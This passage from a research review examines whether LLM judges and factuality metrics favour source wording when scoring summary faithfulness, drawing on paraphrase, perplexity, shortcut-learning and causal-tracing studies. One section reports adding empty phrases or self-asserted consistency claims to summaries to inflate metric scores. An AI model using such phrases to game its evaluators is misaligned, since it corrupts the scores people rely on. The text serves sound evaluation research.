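But the examples are better evidence that the judge is strict about inference than that it prefers copied words. The third interpretation contains almost nothing from its excerpt. The speaker doesn't mention extensive experience or being an educator, at least in the shortened version, so the judge seems to have missed an unsupported claim in a freely worded sentence. The fourth restates the topic and spells out an abbreviation, so a strict judge of faithfulness would be right to pass it, even if it is uninteresting.

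Much of the disagreement may also come from the instructions. The judge had to check whether a response was grounded in the context, whereas the human raters rewarded nuance and depth, which faithfulness doesn't require. A judge with looser rules might have agreed with the raters more often. Min and colleagues' guidelines allow reasonable implications if the original meaning supports them.

The study has other limits as a test of source-wording bias. Han and colleagues chose these cases because the disagreements were extreme, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The models were interpreting single remarks, not summarizing documents, and were instructed not to repeat the speaker's exact wording, so few of the 3,560 sentences are likely to contain long copied passages.

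### LLM summaries against extracts

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026), five small judges almost never chose extractive summaries over LLM summaries, which suggests that they don't strongly prefer copied text. The extractive summaries came from four older methods. LexRank and TextRank pick the sentences most similar to the rest of the document, and SumBasic and KL-Sum pick sentences by how often their words occur in it. Each judge made 1,000 comparisons for each method.

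| Judge | LexRank | TextRank | KL-Sum | SumBasic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 995 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 970 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers show how often the judges chose the LLM summary. The extracts won 35 of 20,000 comparisons, or about one in 570. This is good evidence that these five judges either did not treat copied wording as a sign of overall quality or gave much more weight to other differences. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the result to real advantages of the LLM summaries, such as better coverage of the content and greater fluency.

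It is much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the judges' basic prompt asked which summary was "better overall". An overall preference combines several qualities, and an extract can lose on the total while winning on faithfulness. Suppose a judge privately scores two summaries like this:

| Quality | Extract | LLM summary |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Completeness | 2.0 | 4.5 |
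| Coherence | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The LLM summary wins easily, even though the judge gives the extract half a point more for faithfulness. If both summaries are in fact equally faithful, that half point is a bias, and the overall choice hides it. Let $w$ be the weight on faithfulness, with the rest divided equally between the other two qualities. The extract then wins only if

$$0.5w > 2.75(1-w)$$

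because 2.75 is the LLM summary's average lead on completeness and coherence. Faithfulness would therefore need about 85% of the weight. These scores are invented, but extracts often do have large disadvantages in coherence. The pronouns without clear referents that Zhang, Wan and Bansal found in extractive summaries make a text hard to follow even when every sentence is true.

Length may also have favored the LLM's summaries. Tapwal and colleagues' documents were 500 to 1,200 tokens long, or very roughly 400 to 900 words, and their prompt asked the LLM for a 500-word summary. A summary of that length could contain nearly everything in the document. If the extracts were shorter, the judges may have preferred the LLM's summaries because they were more complete.

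Labels could also have influenced the choice. In another part of the study, the judges compared two paraphrases by the same LLM. Their choices split almost evenly without labels. When labels named the type of system that supposedly wrote each paraphrase, one paraphrase won 75% to 100% of the time, even when the researchers swapped the labels. Tapwal and colleagues do not specify whether the judges saw labels in the comparison with extracts.

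Separate ratings avoid some of these problems. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the LLM judges scored four qualities independently before ranking the summaries overall, and they rated human summaries as more faithful. That result is weaker evidence against source-wording bias than it seems, because the prompt allowed the judges to check some claims against outside references, so a human writer's true additions did not have to lose points. The result might have been different if the judges had used only the source.

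### Overlap with a human summary

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an "overlap bias", but the overlap is with a human summary, not with the source. The researchers had nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, choose the better of two summaries of the same article, one written by a person and the other by an LLM. To reduce the effect of length, they limited the human summaries to between 95 and 105 words and asked the LLMs for about 100. They showed every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary both times.

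The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest model preferred the LLM summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. This is not evidence that the judges dislike wording close to the source, because Fang and colleagues did not measure whether LLM summaries that differed more from the human ones were closer to the source or further from it.

The pattern also has a simple explanation. When two summaries are almost the same, a judge has little reason to prefer either, so their order is more likely to decide the choice. Any preference for LLM summaries, whatever its cause, would therefore shrink as the overlap grew. Fang and colleagues produced the high-overlap summaries by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping many of its long phrases, so at the top of the scale the judges were comparing a human summary with a light rewrite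 of it.

### Predictability and difficulty on SummEval

Two further studies used SummEval, whose 1,600 news summaries come from 16 systems, some of them extractive. Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for properties of a summary that go with high or low scores. One of them, conditional perplexity, measures how hard the summary's words are to predict for a language model that has read the source:

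$$\text{PP}(S \mid D) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(s_i \mid D, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of summary $S$, and $D$ is the source. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Copied text usually has a low perplexity because a model that has just read a sentence can easily predict each next token when the summary repeats it.

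Conditional perplexity correlated with the scores of GPT-4 and several smaller OpenAI models more strongly than readability, length or any other property that Sadeghi and colleagues tested, as we would expect if the judges rewarded source wording. But of these properties, it also correlated most strongly with the human scores, so the judges may only have been agreeing with people. Perplexity is also low for ordinary, fluent phrasing that doesn't come from the source. And the study covered relevance and coherence, not faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether predictable summaries also get higher faithfulness scores than they deserve.

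Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did include faithfulness, under the name of consistency. They ran 17 open-weight judges with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters and asked which summaries were hard to judge. Their statistical model predicts each rating from four things: the summary's overall quality $\theta_i$, the rater's strictness $\rho_r$, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion $\delta_d$, and the step $\tau_c$ between one rating and the next:

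$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The researchers then measured the absolute difference between the actual and predicted ratings. They called a case hard if this difference was above the median for its group of raters, and fitted the model separately for LLMs and people.

| Cases | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
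| Consistency ratings | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence ratings | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Extractive systems, all four criteria | 38.9% | 51.8% |
| Abstractive systems, all four criteria | 53.7% | 49.4% |

Compared with people, the LLM judges had the most trouble with consistency. Their difficulty with extractive systems is more surprising, since copied sentences should be easy to check against the source. A preference for source wording could be one reason, but the difficulty measure doesn't show whether the judges scored extracts higher or lower than predicted. If the model predicts a 4 for an extract's consistency, the case counts as equally hard whether the judges give it a 5 or a 3.

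Even accurate judges could produce large distances here, because the model gives each summary only one overall quality. An extract may deserve a 5 for consistency and a 2 for coherence, and a model that predicts similar ratings on both will be wrong about each. To test for source-wording bias with these data, Cong and colleagues would need to check whether the LLM judges' raw consistency ratings exceed people's ratings by more for extracts than for abstractive summaries.

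## What happens to the score when only the wording changes?

The safest way to isolate the effect of wording is to reword a summary without changing its facts and have the judge score both versions. Researchers have tested only a few LLM judges this way, and their scores changed little on average, while the scores from several older metrics changed a lot.

### One summary in two wordings

If a judge's average score falls when a summary paraphrases the source instead of using its words, the judge has a source-wording bias. To see how much the bias matters, the drop can be compared with the effect of fixing an error, which should raise the score. A drop of 0.05 is serious if fixing an error raises the score by only 0.1, but minor if the fix raises it by 0.5.

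The rewriter, usually an LLM, may make unintended changes, such as making the summary smoother or longer, and the judge may respond to those too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training. Because such side effects can substantially bias the estimate, its method rewrites each text twice. For source wording, an LLM would reword the summary away from the source, then reword the result back toward it, and the researcher would compare those two versions. Both have been through the rewriter, so its side effects should largely cancel out. None of the tests of judges and metrics described below used this correction.

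A paraphrase can also move a summary closer to its source. The rule on subletting was "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord", and one faithful summary was "Renters need the owner's permission in writing before subletting." An LLM paraphrasing that summary could easily write "Tenants need the landlord's written consent before subletting the flat", which would raise coverage from 0.11 to 0.60. A researcher testing for source-wording bias therefore has to measure overlap with the source before and after the edit.

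### Easy and hard summaries

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (NeurIPS 2025), Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace tested six metrics with fact-preserving edits. Five were built or trained to check factuality. QuestEval generates and answers questions, SummaC-Conv is an entailment metric, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck score texts directly. The sixth is an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), prompted to give a consistency score.

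Before editing any summaries, Ramprasad and Wallace checked how well surface features alone could predict the human labels. They trained a small neural network on the word pairs and names that a summary shares with its source, the similarity of their sentences, the share of new words and sentences, and how much shorter the summary is. The network gives each summary a probability $p$ of being faithful, and its confidence is the distance of $p$ from 0.5. They used its predictions to sort a separate set of summaries into three groups:

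| Network's prediction | Confidence in the top 80% | Confidence in the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the human label | Easy | Medium |
| Differs from the human label | Hard | Medium |

All six metrics had a higher AUC on the easy summaries than on the others. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply. GPT-4o-mini and the three trained scorers declined less on the medium group but still did poorly on the hard one.

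This is what we'd expect if the metrics relied partly on surface features. The network would have an AUC of 100% on the easy group and 0% on the hard group, since by definition it is wrong about every hard summary. Any metric that used the same features would make some of the same mistakes.

Errors in the human labels would also cause a drop, because a summary that the network classifies correctly is counted as hard if its label is wrong. Suppose the network classifies 70% of summaries correctly, and 10% of the human labels are wrong at random. Wrong labels then make up about 5% of the cases where the network and the label agree, and about 21% of those where they disagree. A perfect judge would match about 95% of the labels in the first group and 79% in the second, without using any surface features.

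### Corrections and harmless rewrites

The edits are a more direct test. Ramprasad and Wallace started with summaries from a collection called GenAudit, in which people had marked each summary as inconsistent with its source and corrected it with as few changes as possible. They then had an LLM rewrite the originals in eight ways that were meant to leave the facts alone:

- reorder the sentences
- simplify complex sentences
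- shorten the text
- paraphrase it
- replace some common words with synonyms
- use a less varied vocabulary
- rephrase it with a negation
- add an irrelevant sentence from the source

A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score and the eight rewrites about the same score as the original. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections, and SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits. Some metrics' scores changed more after a superficial edit than after a real correction.

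MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a summary a lower score when it was reworded using negation, even though the meaning stayed the same. For example, one summary said that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author "did not realize" the test was not on the day they thought.

GPT-4o-mini did best. It consistently scored the corrected versions higher, and the harmless edits changed its scores little, apart from some sensitivity to negation. A judge that relied heavily on shared words should have changed its scores substantially for paraphrases and synonyms, so these results are evidence against a strong, general source-wording bias in GPT-4o-mini.

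This result is weaker evidence against a small bias. Ramprasad and Wallace did not report how much each edit changed the overlap with the source, and some paraphrases may have increased it. The edited summaries also contained errors, so the results don't show how GPT-4o-mini would score a faithful summary in unusual words. They name GPT-4 as the rewriter in most of the paper but GPT-4o-mini in part of the appendix. If GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, the judge was scoring its own rewrites, and self-preference could have offset a penalty for new wording. They only spot-checked the rewrites.

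### Copied sentences and empty phrases

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary disproportionately raised its score on every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini. In many cases, adding the sentence and leaving the summary's error in place raised the score at least as much as correcting the error.

The judge seems to reward copying, though simple averaging could also produce this result. If one of a summary's three sentences is wrong, the share of correct sentences is 2/3, or 0.67. Adding any correct sentence raises it to 3/4, or 0.75, whether the sentence is copied or reworded. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would also have needed to test a reworded version of the same source sentence.

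They also tried adding phrases with no content. To find phrases that might raise scores, they took the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so one of the test phrases was "the document discusses", which isn't even a complete sentence. Another asserted that the summary was consistent with the document. These are some of the examples they selected:

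| Metric | Subject of the summary | Phrase added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | UK release date of the PlayStation 4 | "The summary entails the information the document discusses" | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people in critical condition | The same | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | "The document discusses" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

On average the effect was smaller. Adding a phrase to the summary raised the scores of these three metrics and UniEval by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did. Replacing the summary with the phrase alone raised them by more than 0.2. These gains were often larger than those from using a stronger model's summaries, such as GPT-4's instead of a small Llama model's.

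This result shows that a metric can agree fairly well with people on ordinary summaries and still give higher scores for text that has nothing to do with faithfulness. The effect isn't source-wording bias, because the phrases didn't come from the sources. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed, even when the added sentence was a claim that the summary was consistent.

### Sources that contradict what the judge knows

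GPT-4o-mini showed a different weakness when Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim has a false version and an article rewritten to support it, so a summary of that article is faithful if it states the false claim instead of the true one.

| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
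| Ordinary article | True | False | 0.2% of cases |
| Rewritten article | False | True | 3.1% of cases |

The judge was about 15 times as likely to make this mistake when the source contradicted its knowledge. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed significantly. Both results fit what Peisakhovsky and colleagues found, that judges tend to accept true details missing from the source.

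In the abstract, Ramprasad and Wallace go further and conclude that the judge "likely relies more on parametric knowledge than on the provided source", where parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training. Their results don't support that, because a judge that relied mainly on this knowledge would have preferred the true summary in most of the rewritten cases, and their judge preferred it in 3.1% of them.

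The test also provides little evidence about whether judges prefer source wording. The rewritten article contains the false name or date, so the supported summary probably also shares more words with the article. A judge would have chosen that summary whether it checked the facts or matched words.

Larger effects appeared when Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models grade answers to questions. The prompt gave each judge a reference answer and asked whether another answer agreed with it. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Half of the answers to be graded matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would be 50% accurate. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

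| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

SciQ had the largest drops. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially far on answers that matched the replaced reference, because the judges often rejected them. A preference for matching words would have had the opposite effect, since those answers repeated the reference's wrong name or term. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and a random replacement can be absurd. One of their examples gives a man who never played football as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. A summary of a real document would rarely conflict with a judge's knowledge so badly.

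There is some disagreement about whether better models will solve this. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers based on passages that sometimes contained false claims. In a sample of 50, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between the people. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage's answer was yes. The answer being graded also said yes and repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

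Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make the problem worse. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate on implausible passages that contradicted what it knew than on passages that agreed with what it knew. But GPT-5.2 was answering questions in that test, not judging answers. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a task closer to judging, and their results are much more encouraging.

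### Long documents

In November 2025, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein extended Ramprasad and Wallace's approach to long sources in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*.

GPT-4o applied seven edits to summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, computer science papers and science fiction stories. The sources' average length ranged from 5,200 to 16,341 tokens.

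None of their six metrics is a general-purpose LLM prompted to act as a judge. Four are from Ramprasad and Wallace's study: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, UniEval and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck that its developers trained for fact checking. The others are SummaC-ZS, a simpler entailment metric, and BARTScore, which measures how easily a language model can predict the summary from the source. This score is close to the inverse of conditional perplexity, so it favours copied text almost by design.

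These are the average scores for the legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Negation | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
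| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores from BARTScore, SummaC-Conv and AlignScore by between a quarter and nearly half. It hardly changed scores from the other three metrics, and UniEval's rose slightly. Synonyms had a large effect only on BARTScore. The effect of rewording also depended on the type of document, since no metric's average fell by more than 0.02 after a paraphrase in the other two fields.

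The legal results may partly reflect real changes in meaning. Mujahid and colleagues did not have people check the edits, and a synonym that is harmless in a story can change a legal term. As in the study by Wu and colleagues, most of the metrics also saw only selected passages of the source, so a paraphrase could have lowered a score by leading to the wrong ones. (MiniCheck could read the whole document.)

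Adding a source sentence raised the average score in 16 of the 18 combinations of metric and field. The exceptions were UniEval on the science papers, where the score didn't change, and MiniCheck on the legal summaries, where it fell. Averaging could explain much of the rise, because a summary's score was the mean of its sentence scores. AlignScore's average on the legal summaries, for example, rose from 0.52 to 0.58. A five-sentence summary that averages 0.52 would rise to 0.60 if the added sentence scored 1.

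### Newer judges

The clearest result for recent LLM judges comes from *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, October 2026), a benchmark in which models read the logs of a failing computer system and write a report on what went wrong. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each report from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference report.

To check that the judges weren't just matching words, the researchers made two altered versions of each of the 90 reference reports, one that kept the meaning but changed the wording and structure as much as possible, and one that changed the meaning but kept as much of the wording as possible. They measured word overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

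| Version | Jaccard similarity | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| New meaning, similar wording | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

A judge that mainly rewarded wording shared with the source would have reversed these scores. Luo and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT did not separate faithfulness from shared wording, because the faithful sentence was often also the one closer to the source's wording.

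The test was fairly easy, though. Two reports with the same number of distinct words and a similarity of 0.56 still share about 72% of those words. The reference reports average 2,400 words, and an LLM told to change the substance of one can introduce many errors, so a low score doesn't show that the judges would notice a single missing word. The judges also compared each report with another report rather than with the logs. A faithfulness judge must first find the relevant parts of a much longer source, and wording might matter more there. Iakovlev and colleagues checked ten reports of each kind by hand.

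Scores may be less stable on finer scales. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paraphrased texts. Their yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content were fairly stable, but their ratings of student essays from 1 to 6 were less so. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 40% of the paraphrased essays the expected rating.

That figure covers ten essays, and Gemini may have misjudged some of them even before the paraphrase. It also doesn't show whether the ratings went up or down. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes such as extra spaces or blank lines disrupted the verdicts more than paraphrasing did. Some of the change in ratings after a paraphrase may therefore come from general instability rather than a preference for particular words.

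### Why earlier studies found a preference

The improvement may come from the newer model. Luo and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4o-mini came out more than a year later. But nobody in these studies ran the same edits on both models, so the prompt or the choice of summaries could also explain the improvement.

The type of judge probably matters too. Godbole and Jia found that the factuality metrics they tested were biased against outputs that were heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of the source. This agrees with the drops for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv on paraphrased legal summaries, but is harder to compare with the GPT-4o-mini result because the outputs they studied differed in more than wording. A heavily paraphrased output may combine several facts or rely on an inference, which can make it harder for a metric to check even if the metric doesn't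 favor the source's words.

The tasks also differ. Han and colleagues criticized Claude 3.5 Sonnet for rewarding surface similarity when it rated interpretations of interviews. A paraphrase test changes the wording but not the interpretation, so it can't detect a judge's reluctance to accept inferences.

Finally, a small bias could be hard to detect on a coarse scale. Suppose new wording lowers a judge's underlying score by 0.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the judge reports the nearest whole number. A drop from 4.8 to 4.7 wouldn't show, because both round to 5. If the underlying scores are spread evenly, about one summary in ten will lose a whole point, and the average will still fall by 0.1. We'd need about 36 pairs for the average drop to be two standard errors from zero, and more if the judge's scores also vary at random. With ten essays, as in the study by Dev and colleagues, we'd expect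 only one rating to change.

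## What could cause the preference, and what can be mistaken for it?

A paraphrase test can show that a judge prefers source wording, but not why. The cause matters because it determines where the preference should appear. A judge that has trouble finding the right passage should do worse on long documents, whereas one that takes its prompt too literally should improve as soon as the prompt changes. There are at least four candidates:

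| Candidate cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A learned shortcut that treats shared words as proof of support | Tested in entailment models and prompted LLMs, on single sentences |
| A preference for predictable text | Tested in LLM judges of chatbot answers |
| Difficulty finding the passage that supports a paraphrase | Conjecture |
| Prompts that ask whether information is "present" in the source | Conjecture |

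None of the tests compared equally faithful summaries, so even the first two causes are still conjectures as explanations of source-wording bias.

### Shared words as a shortcut

Entailment models predict whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to judging whether a one-sentence summary is faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these models often relied on shared words rather than meaning. The paper described three such shortcuts and counted how often each would work in MultiNLI, the crowdsourced dataset the models were trained on.

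| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Pair on which it fails | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
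| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each shortcut is right for 89% to 95% of the training pairs it applies to, so training would rarely correct a model that used it. Of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model could learn these negation pairs as a special case and keep using the shortcut for all other pairs. It would then catch the summary that dropped "not" from the subletting rule, but might pass one that swapped the tenant and the landlord.

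McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs of test sentences from templates. The second sentence used only words from the first, and it followed from the first in half of the pairs. Four models, including BERT, labeled the second sentence as following in nearly every pair, so they were almost always right when it did, but in most cases less than 10% accurate when it didn't. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object changed places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

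Models of this type still have the problem. The fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of the test pairs as entailed. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT model correctly rejected only 9.5% of the false sentences made from rearranged words. Training the model to avoid shortcuts that the researchers' method detected raised this to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

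Prompted LLMs do better, but not uniformly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on samples of the same pairs. The table shows how often five of the models correctly rejected a false second sentence when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | Rearranged words | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
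| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The models chose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". If both "contradiction" and "neutral" count as rejections, random guessing would score 67%, so several of these results are worse than chance. Mistral's scores are misleadingly high, because it also rejected about half of the true sentences.

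The difference between the columns matters for summaries. All the false sentences have a coverage of 1.00, but their densities differ. "The doctor paid the actor" copies runs of two, one and two words, so its density is (2² + 1² + 2²)/5 = 1.8, out of a possible 5. "The actor danced" is a single copied run, so its density is 3, the highest possible for its length. GPT-4 never accepted a false sentence that only shared words with the source, but it accepted about a quarter of those that were unbroken copies. Extracts can mislead in the same way, by copying a clause without the "if" that came before it.

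Examples in the prompt can make the shortcut worse. With three examples from MultiNLI, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on false sentences fell from 83.8% to 38.7% for rearranged words and from 40.2% to 9.3% for complete clauses. The model may have learned the shortcut from the examples, or it may just have become more likely to answer "entailment", since its accuracy on true sentences rose. By contrast, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that a single example considerably raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training. They seem to have drawn the examples from each test's own collection, so for McCoy and colleagues' pairs, the models could have learned from the examples that shared words don't guarantee entailment.

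Yuan and colleagues report that asking models to reason first reduced reliance on shortcuts overall. However, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on complete clauses but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on unbroken runs.

These tests show that some models accept false statements made from the source's words, but that is only half of the suspected bias. A judge with the bias would also score a faithful paraphrase lower than a faithful copy, and McCoy and colleagues' pairs can't test this because they contain no free paraphrases. The LLMs tested are also from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, Iakovlev and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave low scores to reports with similar wording but a different meaning, which a strong overlap shortcut should have prevented.

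### Predictable text

LLM judges may also prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can predict easily. A model that has just read the source can usually predict copied words more easily than a paraphrase. A judge with this preference would therefore tend to favor a summary that copies the source over one that paraphrases it, even if it never compared their wording with the source.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a preference for low-perplexity text in LLM judges of chatbot answers. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, in each of which a person had compared answers from two models. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then measured how often the judge and the people chose the first answer. People also chose low-perplexity answers more often, perhaps because those answers were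 clearer. But four of the six open models tested, including Vicuna 13B from 2023, favoured them more strongly than people did. So did several later Llama models, up to Llama 3.1.

For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that models favour their own text because it is familiar, not because they recognise it as theirs. They couldn't test GPT-4 this way because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

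The finding about chatbot answers could plausibly apply to judging the faithfulness of summaries, but this is untested. Sadeghi and colleagues studied news summaries but didn't cover faithfulness. Wataoka and colleagues also didn't alter the chatbot answers, so something correlated with low perplexity, such as a familiar topic or a conventional layout, could have influenced the judges instead.

Perplexity probably doesn't fully explain judges' preferences, either. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also tended to prefer English to Chinese answers when the difference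 in perplexity was the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that their perplexity measurements may be noisy, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

A test could separate predictability from copying by comparing a summary copied from the source with two paraphrases that use equally little source wording, one by the judge model and one by a person. The judge's own paraphrase should have lower perplexity. If predictability causes the preference, that paraphrase should score closer to the copy than the person's does. Both should score about equally far below the copy if the cause is copied words.

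### Finding the passage and reading the prompt

A judge has to find the relevant part of the source before it can check a claim. A copied sentence matches the source exactly, but to check a paraphrase about "renters", the judge must connect it to a passage about "tenants", perhaps many pages into the source. If it misses the connection, it may call a faithful statement unsupported. This should happen more often with longer sources and rarely when the judge sees only the supporting passage, but no study covered so far has tested LLM judges for this pattern. Systems that select passages by word overlap, as Wu and colleagues' did, can cause the same error by leaving out the passage the judge needs.

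The instructions could also cause the preference. A prompt about whether information is "present" in the source can be read literally, to mean that the source must state the information and not just support it. The prompt that required a sentence to align "explicitly" with the text can be read the same way. The studies of rephrasing didn't test whether "present" and "supported" lead to different scores for the same paraphrase. If they do, the bias comes partly from the instructions, and a different judge model might have it too.

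### Tracing a rating through the model

Researchers can also look for causes inside the judge. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied Themis and Prometheus, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters whose developers trained them to evaluate text. GPT-4o took summaries of CNN/DM articles and added one error to each, of one of eight kinds:

| Readability errors | Adequacy errors |
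|---|---|
| Wrong preposition | Wrong name |
| Wrong tense | Wrong number or date |
| Misspelling | Pronoun or phrase that refers to the wrong thing |
| Words or sentences in the wrong order | Antonym or negation that reverses the meaning |

The division is not always clear. Vasava and Jiang treat a change of tense as a readability issue, but Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from past to present as overstating a scientific finding. Themis typically gave summaries with a wrong tense 4 out of 5, and gave those with wrong names or antonyms 2.

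The main method, causal tracing, locates the parts of the network that respond to an error. The model processes the clean summary and the corrupted one. The researchers then run the corrupted summary again, but replace the internal values at one point in the network with those from the clean run. If $X$ is a measure of the model's rating, such as its average rating weighted by probability, then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

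Suppose the clean summary gets a rating of 4.5, the corrupted one gets 3.0, and the replacement raises the corrupted one's rating to 4.2. The effect is (4.2 − 3.0)/(4.5 − 3.0) = 0.8, so that single replacement recovers 80% of the drop in the rating.

Both models process text through 32 layers in sequence. In the earliest layers, each error showed up at the changed word. The middle layers then used attention, which lets a model draw on other parts of the text. For wrong names and numbers, the effect of attention stayed on the changed word, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as the model retrieving the correct detail from the article. For wrong prepositions, the effect spread over the next two or three tokens, which resembles a grammar check.

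Vasava and Jiang conclude that all adequacy errors stay concentrated on the changed words, but their detailed results support this mainly for names and numbers. Attention effects near the change were weak for antonyms and wrong references, which the model seemed to compare with the article later, at the end of the prompt.

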